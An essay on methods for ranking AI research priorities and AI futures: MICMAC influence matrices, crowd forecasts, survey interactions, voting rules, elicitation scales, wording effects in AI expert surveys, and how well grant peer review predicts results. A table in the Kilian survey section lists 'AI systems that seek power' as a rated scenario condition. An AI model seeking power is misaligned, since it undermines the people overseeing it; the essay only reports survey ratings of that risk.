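Arcade, Godet and colleagues describe the procedure in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*. A group of no more than 12 people agrees on a list of up to 80 variables and defines each one. It then fills in a matrix with a row and a column for every variable. Each cell records how strongly the row's variable acts on the column's: 3 for strong, 2 for average, 1 for weak and 0 (or a blank) for no influence. A list of 70 variables requires almost 5,000 judgements, which take two or three days.

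Only direct influences count, so the group should leave a cell blank if the influence passes through another variable on the list, or if two variables move together only because a third drives both. Each entry is therefore meant to represent a direct cause, whereas any correlation counts in a conditional tree. The group may tire over thousands of cells and lose track of this distinction.

The sum of a variable's row is its influence, and the sum of its column is its dependence. These sums miss indirect effects, such as when a variable acts on only one other variable, which in turn acts on all the rest. MICMAC therefore raises the matrix to successive powers. If every score is 0 or 1, each cell of the squared matrix counts the two-step routes from one variable to another, and each cell of the cubed matrix counts the three-step routes. With scores up to 3, each route counts as the product of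 the scores along it. According to Arcade and colleagues, the ranking is usually stable by the fourth or fifth power, and the software stops at the ninth.

The method then sorts the variables into four types by comparing their influence and dependence with the average:

- **Drivers** have high influence and low dependence.
- **Relays** are high on both, so a push on one spreads widely but may come back to amplify or cancel itself.
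- **Results** have low influence and high dependence.
- **Autonomous variables** are low on both.

(Some studies use other names. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) calls the first three "independent", "linkage" and "dependent".)

### A race, a law and an incident

This example uses invented scores and three variables: a race between AI developers, a law that restrains them, and a warning incident (an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public).

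| Acts on: | Race | Law | Incident | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Law | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Incident | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dependence | 2 | 4 | 4 | |

The race has the most direct influence, while the law and the incident have equal but smaller amounts. Squaring the matrix gives the two-step effects. For example, the race acts on the law through the incident with a strength of 3 × 3 = 9.

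| Acts in two steps on: | Race | Law | Incident | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Law | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Incident | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Dependence | 8 | 14 | 10 | |

The law now ranks above the incident, but only because the totals include the diagonal, which holds effects that return to the variable they came from. Without the diagonal, the two would tie again at 6. They also tie at the third power, with 33 each, and the law ranks higher from the fourth power on.

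The race is a driver in both tables. The law and the incident start as results. After squaring, the law becomes a relay, while the incident falls just below average on both measures and so counts as autonomous, even though it is the main cause of the law. A list of three variables is too short for stable labels, but variables near the average on a longer list could change type just as easily.

A variable's leverage depends at least as much on whether anyone can move it as on how much it influences other variables. A driver looks like a good target because a change in it spreads through the system and meets little resistance, but Arcade and colleagues warn that drivers are often features of the wider environment that nobody inside the system controls. They suggest looking for objectives among the relays that are somewhat more dependent than influential, since deliberate action can move them.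 The law in the example is one of these relays.

The total can also lead a funder to choose the wrong variable, because funders usually care about one outcome, not influence over the whole list. If the aim is to prevent incidents, the law has more influence than the race, even though the race has the most influence overall. Adding the direct and two-step effects on incidents gives the law 1 + 6 = 7 and the race 3 + 1 = 4, because the law also works by slowing the race.

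Results make better indicators because they respond to changes in other variables. If the race intensified, a rise in incidents could reveal it before anyone could observe it inside the companies. But incidents could also rise because the law had weakened, so a variable that depends on many others is a sensitive but ambiguous indicator.

### Numbers without units

A score of 3 means "strong", but a strong influence isn't necessarily three times a weak one. If each grade were worth twice the one below it (1, 2 and 4), the incident's direct influence would be 4 and the law's 3, and the incident would still be ahead at the ninth power.

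The lack of units also makes the weight of indirect effects arbitrary. A chain of two strong links counts as 9, three times as much as one strong direct link, although effects often weaken as they pass along a chain. If we divide every score by three, a strong link passes on a change in full without amplifying it. The race then has an effect of 1.11 on incidents and the law has an effect of 1.00, so the race is again the better target.

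The scores also don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. A race might weaken the law directly, because companies lobby against rules that slow them down, and strengthen it indirectly by causing incidents. MICMAC adds these effects together, although they should partly cancel.

Splitting a variable can also change the order, even when nothing about AI has changed. Suppose the organisers replace "law" with two items, licensing and safety standards, and give each the same links as the original. The incident now acts strongly on two variables, so its direct influence rises from 3 to 6 and it ranks above the race, which has 5.

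Arcade and colleagues describe a 65-variable study of an African country. When the analysts included indirect effects, the results of public aid rose from tenth place to third, and the productivity of investment fell from third to tenth. Arcade and colleagues estimate that about 80% of a typical analysis confirms what the group already thought. They regard this as partial validation, but it is weak because the same people supplied the scores. They see the main benefit in the other 20%, which they say the group should examine critically. That seems right, since a surprising rank may reveal a neglected chain of causes or may come from the scoring scale.

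The method has reached AI, though mostly on national questions in the studies found here.

Khodabakhshian, Pourezzat and Mazari studied Iran's education system, narrowing 35 forces to 18 influential drivers and then to four key ones. They combined the matrix with a literature analysis, a questionnaire and interviews, so it is hard to tell how much the matrix contributed. *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* develops four national scenarios for 2035, from an "AI Vacuum" to an "AI Renaissance", and nobody can check them for years.

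### Adding a crowd's forecasts

The arithmetic takes a group's beliefs about causes as given, however carefully the group fills in the matrix. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to connect such beliefs to measurable trends. Its report *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) described three scenarios for 2025. In the first, tensions between the United States and China rose while the AI industry boomed. In the second, tensions rose while the industry declined and relied more on defence money. In the third, tensions fell while the industry boomed and became more international.

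Page and colleagues broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and chose metrics for each predictor, such as the volume of trade. They drew these links themselves instead of surveying experts about them. People on CSET's forecasting site, Foretell, then predicted the metrics, and the team compared their forecasts with a projection of past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% interval

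For 2021, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure towards higher tensions was 0.9 of its width. The other three metrics for tensions scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace a tenth would have raised the average to 0.8.

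The brief concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. It gave no scenario totals, because further averaging would magnify any errors in how predictors were chosen and weighted. This caution was justified, because a plain average of the published predictors would have put the international scenario first, at about 0.9, with the tense boom at about 0.3. Remote jobs for software engineers, which counted in favour of the international scenario, had a departure of 5.2, far above any other predictor.

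A follow-up, *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), did ask experts about causes. It surveyed 17 people from defence, industry and academia about relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. They judged how six factors would affect the relationship. They also forecast 19 metrics, as did 382 people on Foretell. The experts mostly agreed about the effects. For example, 82% thought more Chinese military aggression would improve the relationship, and 76% thought more protests in Silicon Valley would damage it.

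Among the experts, 24% expected a stronger American technology sector to improve the relationship and 29% expected it to do harm. Those who were optimistic about the relationship forecast that the largest technology companies would have revenue of $2.6 trillion a year by mid-2024, while the other experts forecast $2.3 trillion. The crowd agreed with the lower forecast, but this couldn't settle whether optimism was justified, because the experts disagreed about whether higher revenue would help the relationship.

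The crowd's forecasts may have been fairly good. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* reports a favourable early comparison, but some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so some forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

### When one variable changes the effect of another

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, covered much more of AI's future. They divided it into 14 dimensions, such as timelines and race dynamics, each with three or four possible conditions. They count 47 conditions, though their results list 46. The conditions can combine in 15,116,544 ways. Researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums returned 79 surveys rating the conditions' likelihood and 42 rating their impact on society and security. Many respondents found impact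 harder to judge.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, from human-level AI to superintelligence within days | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek power | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Powerful AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| International cooperation on AI | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Strong safety standards across companies | 0.12 | 0.49 |

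Kilian and colleagues describe the last two as having the lowest impact. But the scale appears to run from greatly improving security to greatly harming it, with no effect in the middle. If so, strong standards scored as far from the middle as a fast takeoff, which means respondents expected them to improve security as much as a fast takeoff would harm it. A funder who read the column as a ranking of importance would put two of the most promising targets at the bottom.

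The likelihoods aren't ordinary probabilities either. The three timelines barely overlap, yet their scores add up to 151%.

While the survey was open, one reader objected that the right answer often depended on the other variables. For instance, a fast takeoff that people expected would be very different from one that surprised them. Other participants worried that some dimensions depended on one another. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently and said they would evaluate the connections separately.

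The study scored each pair of conditions by averaging their separate ratings. Human-level AI had an impact score of 0.74 and a competitive takeoff 0.50, so the pair got 0.62. An average always lies between the two scores, so it can't show that two conditions are worse together than either is alone, or that one makes the other harmless. The pair also got a likelihood score of 0.53, higher than the 0.51 for human-level AI alone, although two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than either one is to occur at all. The study also reports correlations between conditions, but calculates them from the same separate ratings, so they can't show how one condition changes the effect of another.

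Convergence Analysis credits the study with reducing millions of combinations to four scenarios and with treating the variables as connected. The first point is fair, but the second is too generous if the connections come from averages. Averages miss cases like one that Convergence Analysis itself describes, in which someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if aligning AI turns out to be easy. A single rating for "AGI in five years" combines the two cases, so respondents who weigh them differently because they disagree about alignment will seem to disagree about timelines.

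MICMAC has the same weakness, even though its purpose is to study connections. The law's effect on the race has a score of 2 whether or not an incident has happened, and multiplying the matrix only adds up separate chains. But a law might do little until an incident persuades regulators to enforce it.

Organisers can measure such an interaction by asking about all four combinations of two variables:

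interaction = risk with both − risk with only A − risk with only B + risk with neither

A result of zero means the two effects add together. In the earlier example of secrecy and the number of organisations controlling AI, the interaction is 10 − 30 − 30 + 10 = −40 points.

Asking experts about every pair is difficult because the 46 conditions in the Kilian survey form 981 pairs across different dimensions. In a study of Germany's energy transition, *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) gives a similar task to five simulated experts, who judge how far each possible state of one variable supports or hinders each state of another. This method shows whether each influence is positive or negative, which MICMAC does not, and spares people the tedious work, but it replaces experts' beliefs about causes with a language model's judgments. It also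 considers one cause at a time, so it can't show whether two causes reinforce each other. For a survey of people, it would be more practical to use a rough matrix to pick five or ten pairs suspected of interacting, and ask about the four combinations only for those.

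## How wording, scales and counting rules change the order

Suppose seven experts rate three research areas, A, B and C, from 1 to 5. Their ratings are invented.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Two experts | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Two experts | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An organiser could turn these ratings into a ranking in at least five reasonable ways.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
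|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| Mean rating | 3.86 | 3.43 | 3.00 | A |
| Borda points (2 for a first place, 1 for a second) | 6 | 9 | 6 | B |
| Rivals beaten in a majority vote | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Ratings of 4 or more | 3 | 4 | 4 | B and C tie |

A has the highest mean because three people love it and the other four find it acceptable. B has the most Borda points because nobody puts it last. In one-to-one votes, B beats A by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2. A would also lose to C, despite its higher mean.

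Ranking by the mean rating makes sense if a 5 stands for a lot more good than a 3 and everyone uses the scale in the same way. Ranking by the number of ratings of 4 or more suits a funder who wants projects that many experts would support. The organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers, because afterwards they could pick the rule that puts their preferred option first.

### Arrow's theorem

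In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every rule for combining rankings has a serious flaw. Suppose people can rank three or more items in any order they like. A good rule should always produce a consistent group ranking, and it should also meet three conditions:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone puts Z.
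- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more areas can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Majority votes between pairs of areas can produce an inconsistent order. If one person ranks the areas A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Borda points, which score each area by its position in each person's ranking, break the condition that the order of two areas should not depend on how people rank a third. Organisers can therefore change the order of two areas by splitting or merging others on the list.

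For example, suppose they split A into three narrower areas, and all seven experts rank these next to each other in the same order. With five items, a first place is worth 4 points and a last place 0. The top-ranked part of A now wins with 20 points to B's 17, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Splitting an item can lower its rank when only first choices count. If A has three votes and B and C have two each, A wins. But if A is split and each of its supporters chooses a different part, those parts get one vote each, and B and C tie for first place. Merging B and C while keeping A whole would also put A second, by 4 votes to 3.

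*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, gives each question one to three stars for importance. Fourteen of the questions ask about single parameters in Ajeya Cotra's model of when there will be enough computing power to train transformative AI. Twelve of these have one star and two have two stars. A single parameter can be a small part of an important question, so one question about the model's overall forecast might well have received three stars.

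Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, and ratings avoid it because they also record how strongly people feel. If everyone keeps their ratings of X and Y the same, adding Z to the list can't change the order of X and Y by mean rating. But someone who sees an outstanding new item may rate the others lower.

Averaging ratings also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. If A's three supporters were just generous and would have given it a 4 on a stricter reading of the scale, its mean would fall to 3.43, the same as B's. The organisers could correct for generosity by rescaling each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. B would then win with a mean of 0.54, against 0.43 for both A and C. But this correction would be a mistake if A's supporters really felt more strongly than the others.

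### Unequal steps and a low ceiling

Averaging even one person's ratings can be misleading if the steps on the scale are unequal. Suppose one area gets a 5 and a 3, and another gets two 4s. Both have a mean of 4. But if each step stands for ten times as much good, a 3 counts as 1, a 4 as 10 and a 5 as 100. The first area then averages 50.5 and the second 10, so the first is worth about five times as much. Gekker and colleagues assumed tenfold steps for ratings of 3 and above in their security ranking. Taking a plain mean assumes equal steps, and nobody has shown that experts think of the scale in either way.

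Multiplying two mean ratings, as O'Brien and colleagues did for importance and tractability, also requires a scale with a true zero. Access control scored 4.75 and 2.75 in their survey, for a product of 13.06. A hypothetical area with 3.6 on both measures would score 12.96 and rank just below it. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would score 6.56 and the hypothetical area 6.76, reversing their order. The choice between 1 and 0 for "strongly disagree" is arbitrary, but it changes how much a low rating reduces the product.

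The scale also can't separate areas that both get the top rating. A respondent might think that research in one area would prevent a disaster with a thousand deaths and research in another would prevent one with a million. The survey counts both disasters as severe harm, and the respondent can't give either area a stronger answer than "strongly agree". Two areas in the survey have an average importance of exactly 5, and the ratings can't show whether one is ten or a hundred times as important as the other.

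### Asking how many times better

Asking for ratios removes the ceiling of a fixed rating scale. In Nuño Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, compared 15 pieces of writing. These ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed two pieces at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs with a sorting method that prevented circular answers, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Each researcher spent an hour or two on the exercise.

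The researchers ranked the pieces in a fairly similar order but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable piece about 100,000 times as valuable as the least (5.1 factors of ten), while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about four trillion (12.6 factors of ten). The average range was 7.6 factors of ten.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one piece twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Those ratios make the first piece 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 33. In another case, two chains of comparisons between the same pair of documents gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

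The counting rule also matters when ratios contradict each other. Sempere multiplied the ratios along each route and took the geometric mean of the products. For Yagudin's four answers, that would give √(400 × 33), or about 115. One commenter suggested placing every piece on a logarithmic scale and minimising the squared errors across all the comparisons. For the same answers, this spreads the contradiction evenly and gives about 62. Both methods are defensible, but the first result is nearly twice the second.

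Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a standard for judging new projects, but the results made him more sceptical of it. Some participants weren't sure whether "value" included everything that followed from a piece of research or only what would not have happened without it. One of them, Linch Zhang, commented that he had little intuition about such effects unless he had thought deeply about a piece, because most of the impact depended on whether a few specific events followed.

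The wide ranges could still be right. Leech defended a factor of 100 billion between a short wiki article and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by multiplying 100,000 times as many readers by an issue 1,000 times as important and 1,000 times as many new points. Another commenter cited an argument that charities in the same field usually differ by less than a factor of five. A scale that stops at 5 can't show which view is correct. Sempere's documents varied much more than the areas on a typical research list, so they probably overstate the differences a funder would find there.

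### Picking the best and the worst

Ratios are hard to estimate, and best-worst scaling asks for less. The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed it in the late 1980s. Each respondent sees four or five items, picks the most and least important, and then does the same with other sets. The simplest score is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

Picking the most and least important of four items gives the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. As in a wiki survey, respondents can't call everything very important, and those who tend to give high ratings have no extra influence.

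If the seven experts judge all three areas in one set, B gets a net best-worst score of +2, and A and C get −1 each. With three items, best-worst scores give the same order as Borda points, so splitting an item can distort best-worst scores too.

This method has three practical difficulties. A respondent would need 63 screens to see each of 105 research areas three times in sets of five, so organisers would have to show each person part of the list and combine the answers with a statistical model. Many experts would also have to compare areas outside their own field. Finally, the scores are relative, so the best item on a poor list still gets a high score. Organisers could partly fix this by including a project whose value the funder already knows.

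### Publishing uncertainty in ranks

CHNRI organisers can bootstrap their scores and use the same method to check how stable the ranking is. After resampling the seven experts thousands of times, they can report how often each item came first, or the range that contained its rank in 95% of the samples.

By mean rating, A comes first in 64% of bootstrap draws, B in 27% and C in 9%. By Borda points, B comes first outright in 65% of draws. The percentages for mean rating are more useful than the means themselves, which make A look like a clear winner. But bootstrapping measures only the effect of who happened to answer, so organisers should also publish the ranks under more than one counting rule. Better still, they could publish the anonymous ratings so that readers can apply their own rules.

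### How wording moved a forecast by decades

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys of AI researchers about when AI will match people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The organisers asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. They asked 774 the same question about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

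An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem further away. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024)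 add that people may associate occupations with physical work, or may have been thinking of adoption despite the instructions.

The answer format also mattered. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years.

Effects this large can put forecasts in an impossible order. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems within 27 years, but an even chance of doing every task, which would include solving those problems, within 24. (AI has since solved some such problems, more than two decades earlier than forecast.) Wording could also distort a ranking of research areas, because each area has its own description. Wording that raised every score equally would not change the order,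 but a vivid description of one area could raise that area's score alone.

The order also depends on the criterion. In the same survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Alignment would therefore rank higher on a list ordered by importance than on one ordered by the value of immediate work. Some changes in wording have no visible effect. When the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI, and the two halves gave almost the same answers.

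Analysts can also get different dates from the same answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) got 2073 by merging the questions about tasks and occupations and using medians instead of means. He found that people had reported the date for tasks far more often than the much later date for occupations. He favours showing the range of opinion and merging the two questions, but has very low confidence that medians are better than means.

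His reason for doubt applies to any ranking built from probabilities. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, almost the same as if the lower forecast had been 1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1%. This method gives extreme forecasts more weight, which is a mistake if the forecasters who make them are overconfident.

The 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, published an *FAQ* in October 2025 that mentions a fourth survey from 2024 with results "coming soon". In April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated 2047 as the date given by the most recent large expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts of when AGI will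 arrive, but from a different panel, so comparing them with the 2023 dates wouldn't show how opinion had changed.

The same panel's first survey described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched events best. The institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected the report after objections from critics, including titotal in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. A respondent could give this answer without expecting rapid progress at all, if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and the rest would choose another.

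*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, reports the most extreme framing effect, which comes from one of the institute's earlier studies. Members of the public who answered in percentages put the median risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. Those who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, put it at 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts says it knows of only one such result. AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher risks than those who haven't, so more familiarity with small probabilities may not lower their answers.

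### Who doesn't answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but it can bias the results if their views differ. Suppose half of all experts favour area A, and 20% of those who favour it reply, compared with 10% of everyone else. The overall response rate is 15%, and two-thirds of the replies favour A, although only half of experts do. Surveying ten times as many people in the same way would reduce random error but not this bias.

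Grace and colleagues took more care than most to limit and check for bias in who replied. Their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. They offered everyone $50, after payment substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. They also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate, expected human-level AI sooner and saw more risk. Correcting for where people had studied would therefore make the forecasts earlier and more worrying, though critics of the survey usually suspect the opposite.

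Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more eager to reply. AI Impacts thinks this is probably true of safety researchers, some of whom wrote to check that colleagues had received an invitation. But respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment as the whole group, 5%. This is good evidence that the respondents most interested in the subject didn't produce that figure. It doesn't show what the 85% who didn't reply think, and it doesn't apply to small surveys, where a few eager people could easily decide which area ranks first.

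In 2024, invitees who declined to take part could say why. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said they had declined partly because they didn't want the research to help campaigns to slow AI or draw attention from systemic problems to long-term risks.

### Answering to change the result

An expert who wants to influence a ranking can do more by exaggerating than by refusing to answer. In the earlier example of seven experts, if the two who like B best lower their ratings of A from 3 to 1, A's mean falls to 3.29 and B wins with 3.43. If A's three supporters respond by lowering B from 2 to 1, B falls to 3.00 and A wins again. A funder could then learn less from the ratings about what the experts believed.

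Voters can try a different tactic under Borda scoring, but it can backfire. If A's supporters all move B to last place to help A, B drops to 6 points and C rises to 9, so C, their least favorite option, wins.

Changing the voting rule can't entirely remove strategic voting. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about rules that allow three or more possible winners and leave nothing to chance. Under any such rule, either one person decides the result or someone will sometimes need to know how others are voting in order to vote well. The theorem covers ratings as well as rankings.

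There is little direct evidence that respondents exaggerate in polls about AI research, partly because most of the polls are anonymous. In Sempere's exercise, which named its participants, Zhang valued one of his own posts much more highly than others did. This could be bias, but he may have known more about the post's effects, and he valued another of his own pieces less than most of the group did. The incentive to exaggerate is probably strongest when a ranking will decide who gets money, the respondents work in the areas being ranked, and only a few people rate each area. Organisers could at least ask respondents which areas they work in and publish the ranking with and without their ratings of those areas.

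### When more respondents help

The usual defence of polling many experts is that their errors cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose there are two options, one of them is better, and each person independently has a probability p of choosing it. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

P = sum of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n ÷ 2

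where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse, and at 40% a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which may not be true if people disagree about values. It also assumes independent errors, but experts on AI read many of the same papers. Suppose that on 70% of questions the shared evidence is good and each person is right 75% of the time, while on the other 30% it is misleading and each person is right only 25% of the time. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 11 is right only about 69% of the time, and no group of any size can do better than 70%, because the majority is usually wrong when the evidence is misleading.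 Respondents who can see one another's votes may also copy them, which would add more shared errors.

Averages of ratings have the same limit. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 53 respondents are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and 2,778 are worth about 5.0. Nobody knows the true correlation for questions about AI research, and it surely varies between questions. But if it is anywhere near 0.2, organisers who already have 50 similar experts would gain much more from finding a few with different training and sources of information than from inviting thousands like the ones they have.

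The usual margin of error doesn't include errors shared by everyone who gets the same answer format. In the 2023 survey, each format went to hundreds of researchers, enough to estimate each group's average fairly precisely, but the two averages were 17 years apart. More respondents would have made both averages more precise without bringing them closer together. The organisers could see the problem only because they asked the question in both formats.

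## Whether experts can tell in advance which research will matter

Even a carefully worded survey with hundreds of respondents would be a poor guide if experts couldn't tell in advance which research would succeed. Nobody seems to have checked a ranking of AI research areas against later results. But medical funders have decades of reviewers' scores that researchers can compare with what the grants produced, and since 2025 several teams have run similar tests on ideas in AI.

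### What grant scores predict

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score each grant application. The agency converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the grants' later results. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The economists compared grants from the same panel and year and adjusted for each applicant's record and institution, so the panels weren't just rewarding famous scientists.

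Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data and were much more pessimistic about how well the scores predict productivity. Many of the grants had scores too poor to win funding today, so Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 with a score of 20 or better. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out, and even among those with a perfect 0, 17% produced no citations.

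The two results are compatible. In the re-analysis, each percentile point was associated with 9.6 citations, so a typical difference in score (5.6 points) was associated with about 54 citations, almost a fifth of the average grant's 291. But citations varied much more than that between grants, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full data. The 54 citations are less than a tenth of that standard deviation, and squaring this fraction gives the 1% of the variation in citations that scores explain.

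An agency that makes thousands of grants can therefore gain a fair amount by following the scores, because good and bad luck average out. If a funder chose just five AI research areas, its results would depend mostly on luck. That funder could trust the difference between the top and bottom of a ranking more, since Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones.

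The comparison with AI surveys is loose. A research area covers many projects, so its average result should be easier to predict than a single grant's, but citations are much easier to predict than disasters averted. Neither analysis could show what the rejected applications would have achieved.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers can't all be right if they give the same proposal very different scores. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in converting weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.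 This is a problem for the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues because different people rated different research areas, so a half-point gap between two areas could come entirely from differences in how the raters score.

Measured agreement between reviewers is higher when the proposals differ more in quality. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several studies with low agreement had used a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and that a later analysis of the full range found reliability of around 0.6. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of that difference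 arises because "not fundable" covered scores from 2.0 to 5.0 and "fundable" only 1.0 to 1.9, so two reviewers could be a whole point apart on a weak proposal and still agree to reject it.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, falls between these results. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. Specialists disagreed with one another slightly more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Reviewers' stable habits explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the particular application explained far more. Training reviewers or replacing those who disagree most with others would therefore probably help little.

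Adding reviewers does help. If r is the reliability of one person's score, the average of k people's scores has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Earlier studies cited by Hesselberg and colleagues found agreement between reviewers (r) of 0.17 to 0.37, with 0.29 at one Norwegian funder. If AI experts agree about as well as that funder's reviewers, reliability in the O'Brien ranking ranges from 0.55 for areas with three raters, the minimum, to 0.87 for areas with 16, the maximum. Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, would take eight raters. But adding raters can't correct errors that they all share.

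### Knowing a field and favouring it

O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate areas they knew, which could lead them to favour their own areas. Li, one of the two economists behind the 2015 analysis, later studied the trade-off between expertise and bias at the NIH. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. She identified these reviewers by whether they had cited the applicant's work in their own research, a sign that they worked on something very similar (American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, 2017). Excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects, measured by later citations, by about 3%.

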